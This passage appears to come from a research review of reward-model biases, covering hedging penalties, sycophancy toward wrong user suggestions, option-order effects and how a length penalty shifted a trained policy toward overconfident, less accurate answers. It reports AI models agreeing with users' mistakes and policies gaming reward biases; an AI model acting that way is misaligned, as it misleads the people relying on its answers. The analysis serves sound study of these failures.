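[r(correct, hedged) − r(correct, direct)] − [r(wrong, hedged) − r(wrong, direct)],

should be negative. The bias is a penalty for hedging that applies regardless of correctness. The experiment produced all four scores for each question, which is enough to calculate the interaction without running the models again, but the paper reports only how often one answer beats another.

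Those percentages can hide an interaction when the overall penalty is large. On one general-knowledge benchmark, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the direct version of a correct answer 99.7% of the time when it could answer the question and 98.6% when it couldn't. After the researchers removed the direction for hedging from its activations, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%, so its preference now depended on whether it could answer the question. The original scores may have contained the same dependence, hidden by a penalty large enough to decide almost every comparison.

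Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, involves an interaction between the prompt and the response. Fein and colleagues took questions that reward models answered correctly and changed the prompts so that the user suggested a wrong answer. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Each flip shows that the suggestion affected the two answers' scores differently, since an equal change to both would have left the margin between them the same.

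The DeBERTa model followed wrong suggestions 63% of the time and correct ones only 60% of the time, even though it had answered all of these questions correctly without a suggestion. Adding any suggestion seems to have made it less accurate, so the 63% figure doesn't show that it was agreeing with the user. The AllenAI model followed correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and wrong ones 58% of the time, which looks much more like agreement.

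Removing a single direction from the Llama-based Skywork model's activations reduced its agreement with wrong suggestions on one benchmark from 30.5% to 17.7%. But when the model had initially been wrong and the user was right, agreement also fell, from 35.9% to 16.0%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures the preference for agreement without editing responses. It samples 64 answers that agree with a user's mistake and 64 that correct it, then compares their average scores. The agreeing answers scored higher for a significant share of prompts, but answers that correct a user may also be longer or more cautious, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of agreement.

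The five reward models were also sensitive to the order of the options in a question. Accuracy on math questions differed by 37 percentage points for the DeBERTa model, and by 24 points for the Llama-based Skywork model, depending on whether the question listed the correct option first or last. This effect is separate from the sensitivity of joint models to the order of the two responses.

The evidence about writing style is only correlational. For each of 4,800 responses, Fein and colleagues measured how predictable the text was to one language model compared with nine others, to estimate whether it resembled that model's style. The correlations with reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Verhoeven and colleagues found that which language model wrote a response was one of the strongest predictors of what reward models memorized. Neither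 result separates style from quality, since some language models also write better answers.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, as well as He and colleagues, searched for unknown drivers. They added examples such as triple spaces and precise-looking uncertainty to this list, but they mostly tested each driver separately.

### When one bias replaces another

Removing a driver from the reward can shift a policy toward a different one. *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the reward

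r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens in y) / 100,

using the Llama-based Skywork reward model for r and setting λ to 0, 4 or 8, with four training runs for each. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the largest one.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the policy expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
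| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 = chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. When trained without the penalty, the policy stayed as accurate and as confident as before training, so the penalty caused the harm. The policy may have become more confident because expressing doubt takes words.

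This kind of substitution can happen without any interaction between length and confidence in the reward model, as long as careful answers tend to be longer. Suppose a careful answer of 200 tokens scores 5 and a blunt answer of 170 tokens scores 4.5. With λ = 4, the penalties are 8 and 6.8, so the rewards become −3 and −2.3, and the blunt answer wins. An analysis of interactions in the reward model could therefore miss the problem, because the connection between length and confidence is in the answers the policy can write.

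The relationship between length and sycophancy may change direction between settings. *Reward Bias Substitution* examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who described a personal conflict in which other readers had judged them to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and prompt. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), longer answers from Google's Gemini models received slightly higher sycophancy ratings overall, with a rank correlation of 0.18. For prompts that invited flattery, however, the correlation was −0.16, because the most sycophantic answers were short and effusive. Both studies measured language models' answers, not reward models' scores. If the patterns hold during training, a length penalty could make a policy more sycophantic on some prompts and less so on others.

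A benchmark with a fixed set of responses can't detect such a shift reliably. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves this by constructing four cases that differ only in the policy before training. The original reward, the corrected reward and the true quality of every benchmark response are the same in all four, so the benchmark results are identical. After training, the correction succeeds in the first case. In the second, it improves quality but shifts another bias. In the third, it shifts the bias and lowers quality, and in the fourth, it lowers quality without a shift. Developers therefore have to examine the trained policy's answers and measure more than the bias they targeted. None of the 30 published mitigation studies the paper reviews reports enough to show that a bias was removed rather than replaced.

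### A reward model with explicit interaction terms

One study does report that interactions matter to a reward model. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four measured features to reward models: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it refuses the request, and its similarity to the prompt. They conclude that individual features have weak effects but that their interactions influence preference learning. Their score is

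r(x, y) = w·h + φ·f + ψ·(h ⊙ f),

where h is the language model's representation of the prompt and response, f contains the four features, and w, φ and ψ are learned weights. The last term multiplies the text representation by the features, so length can matter more for some texts than for others. Both h and f describe a single response, so these are within-response interactions, and there are none across the pair on the margin.

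The formula also has no term that multiplies one added feature by another, such as toxicity by length, so those features could interact only indirectly, through the text representation. The paper doesn't report the values of ψ or test a model without the last term, so it doesn't directly measure any interaction.

The evidence it does offer is how well the best model predicted people's choices with different features:

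| Features added | AUC | Gain over text alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | |
| Length | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Toxicity | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Refusal | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Similarity to prompt | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| All four | 0.84 | 0.10 |

All four features together helped more than any one of them, but less than the 0.16 that their separate gains add up to. The shortfall suggests that the features partly duplicate one another rather than becoming more useful in combination. It doesn't rule out interactions in the scores, because AUC measures accuracy and gets harder to improve as it rises. The researchers report results for six of the 16 possible feature combinations, and all 16 would be needed to calculate how the features interact in their effect on accuracy.

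The claim of weak individual effects rests instead on dataset statistics. Chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and about 72% to 73% of both contained refusals. These figures describe annotators' choices and don't show how much changing length or toxicity would alter the reward model's score. The study also uses SHAP and LIME to explain scores, but it applies them to words in each response separately and reports no interactions between words.

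Verhoeven and colleagues come closer to explaining a comparison because they apply SHAP to differences between the chosen and rejected responses. They trained a small network to predict from these differences how likely the reward models were to get a comparison right, then calculated each feature's credit. The network explained 38% to 52% of the variation for comparisons the reward models hadn't trained on. The credits are for single features and describe the small network's predictions of accuracy, not the reward model's margin.

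Calculating interactions from that network would be misleading. Suppose its prediction included the difference in length, L, multiplied by the difference in politeness, P:

(L_A − L_B)(P_A − P_B) = L_A P_A − L_A P_B − L_B P_A + L_B P_B.

Each of the two middle terms combines a feature of one response with a feature of the other. These terms would look like cross-response interactions even though the reward models scored every response separately, and would disappear if the explainer used the reward models' margins instead.
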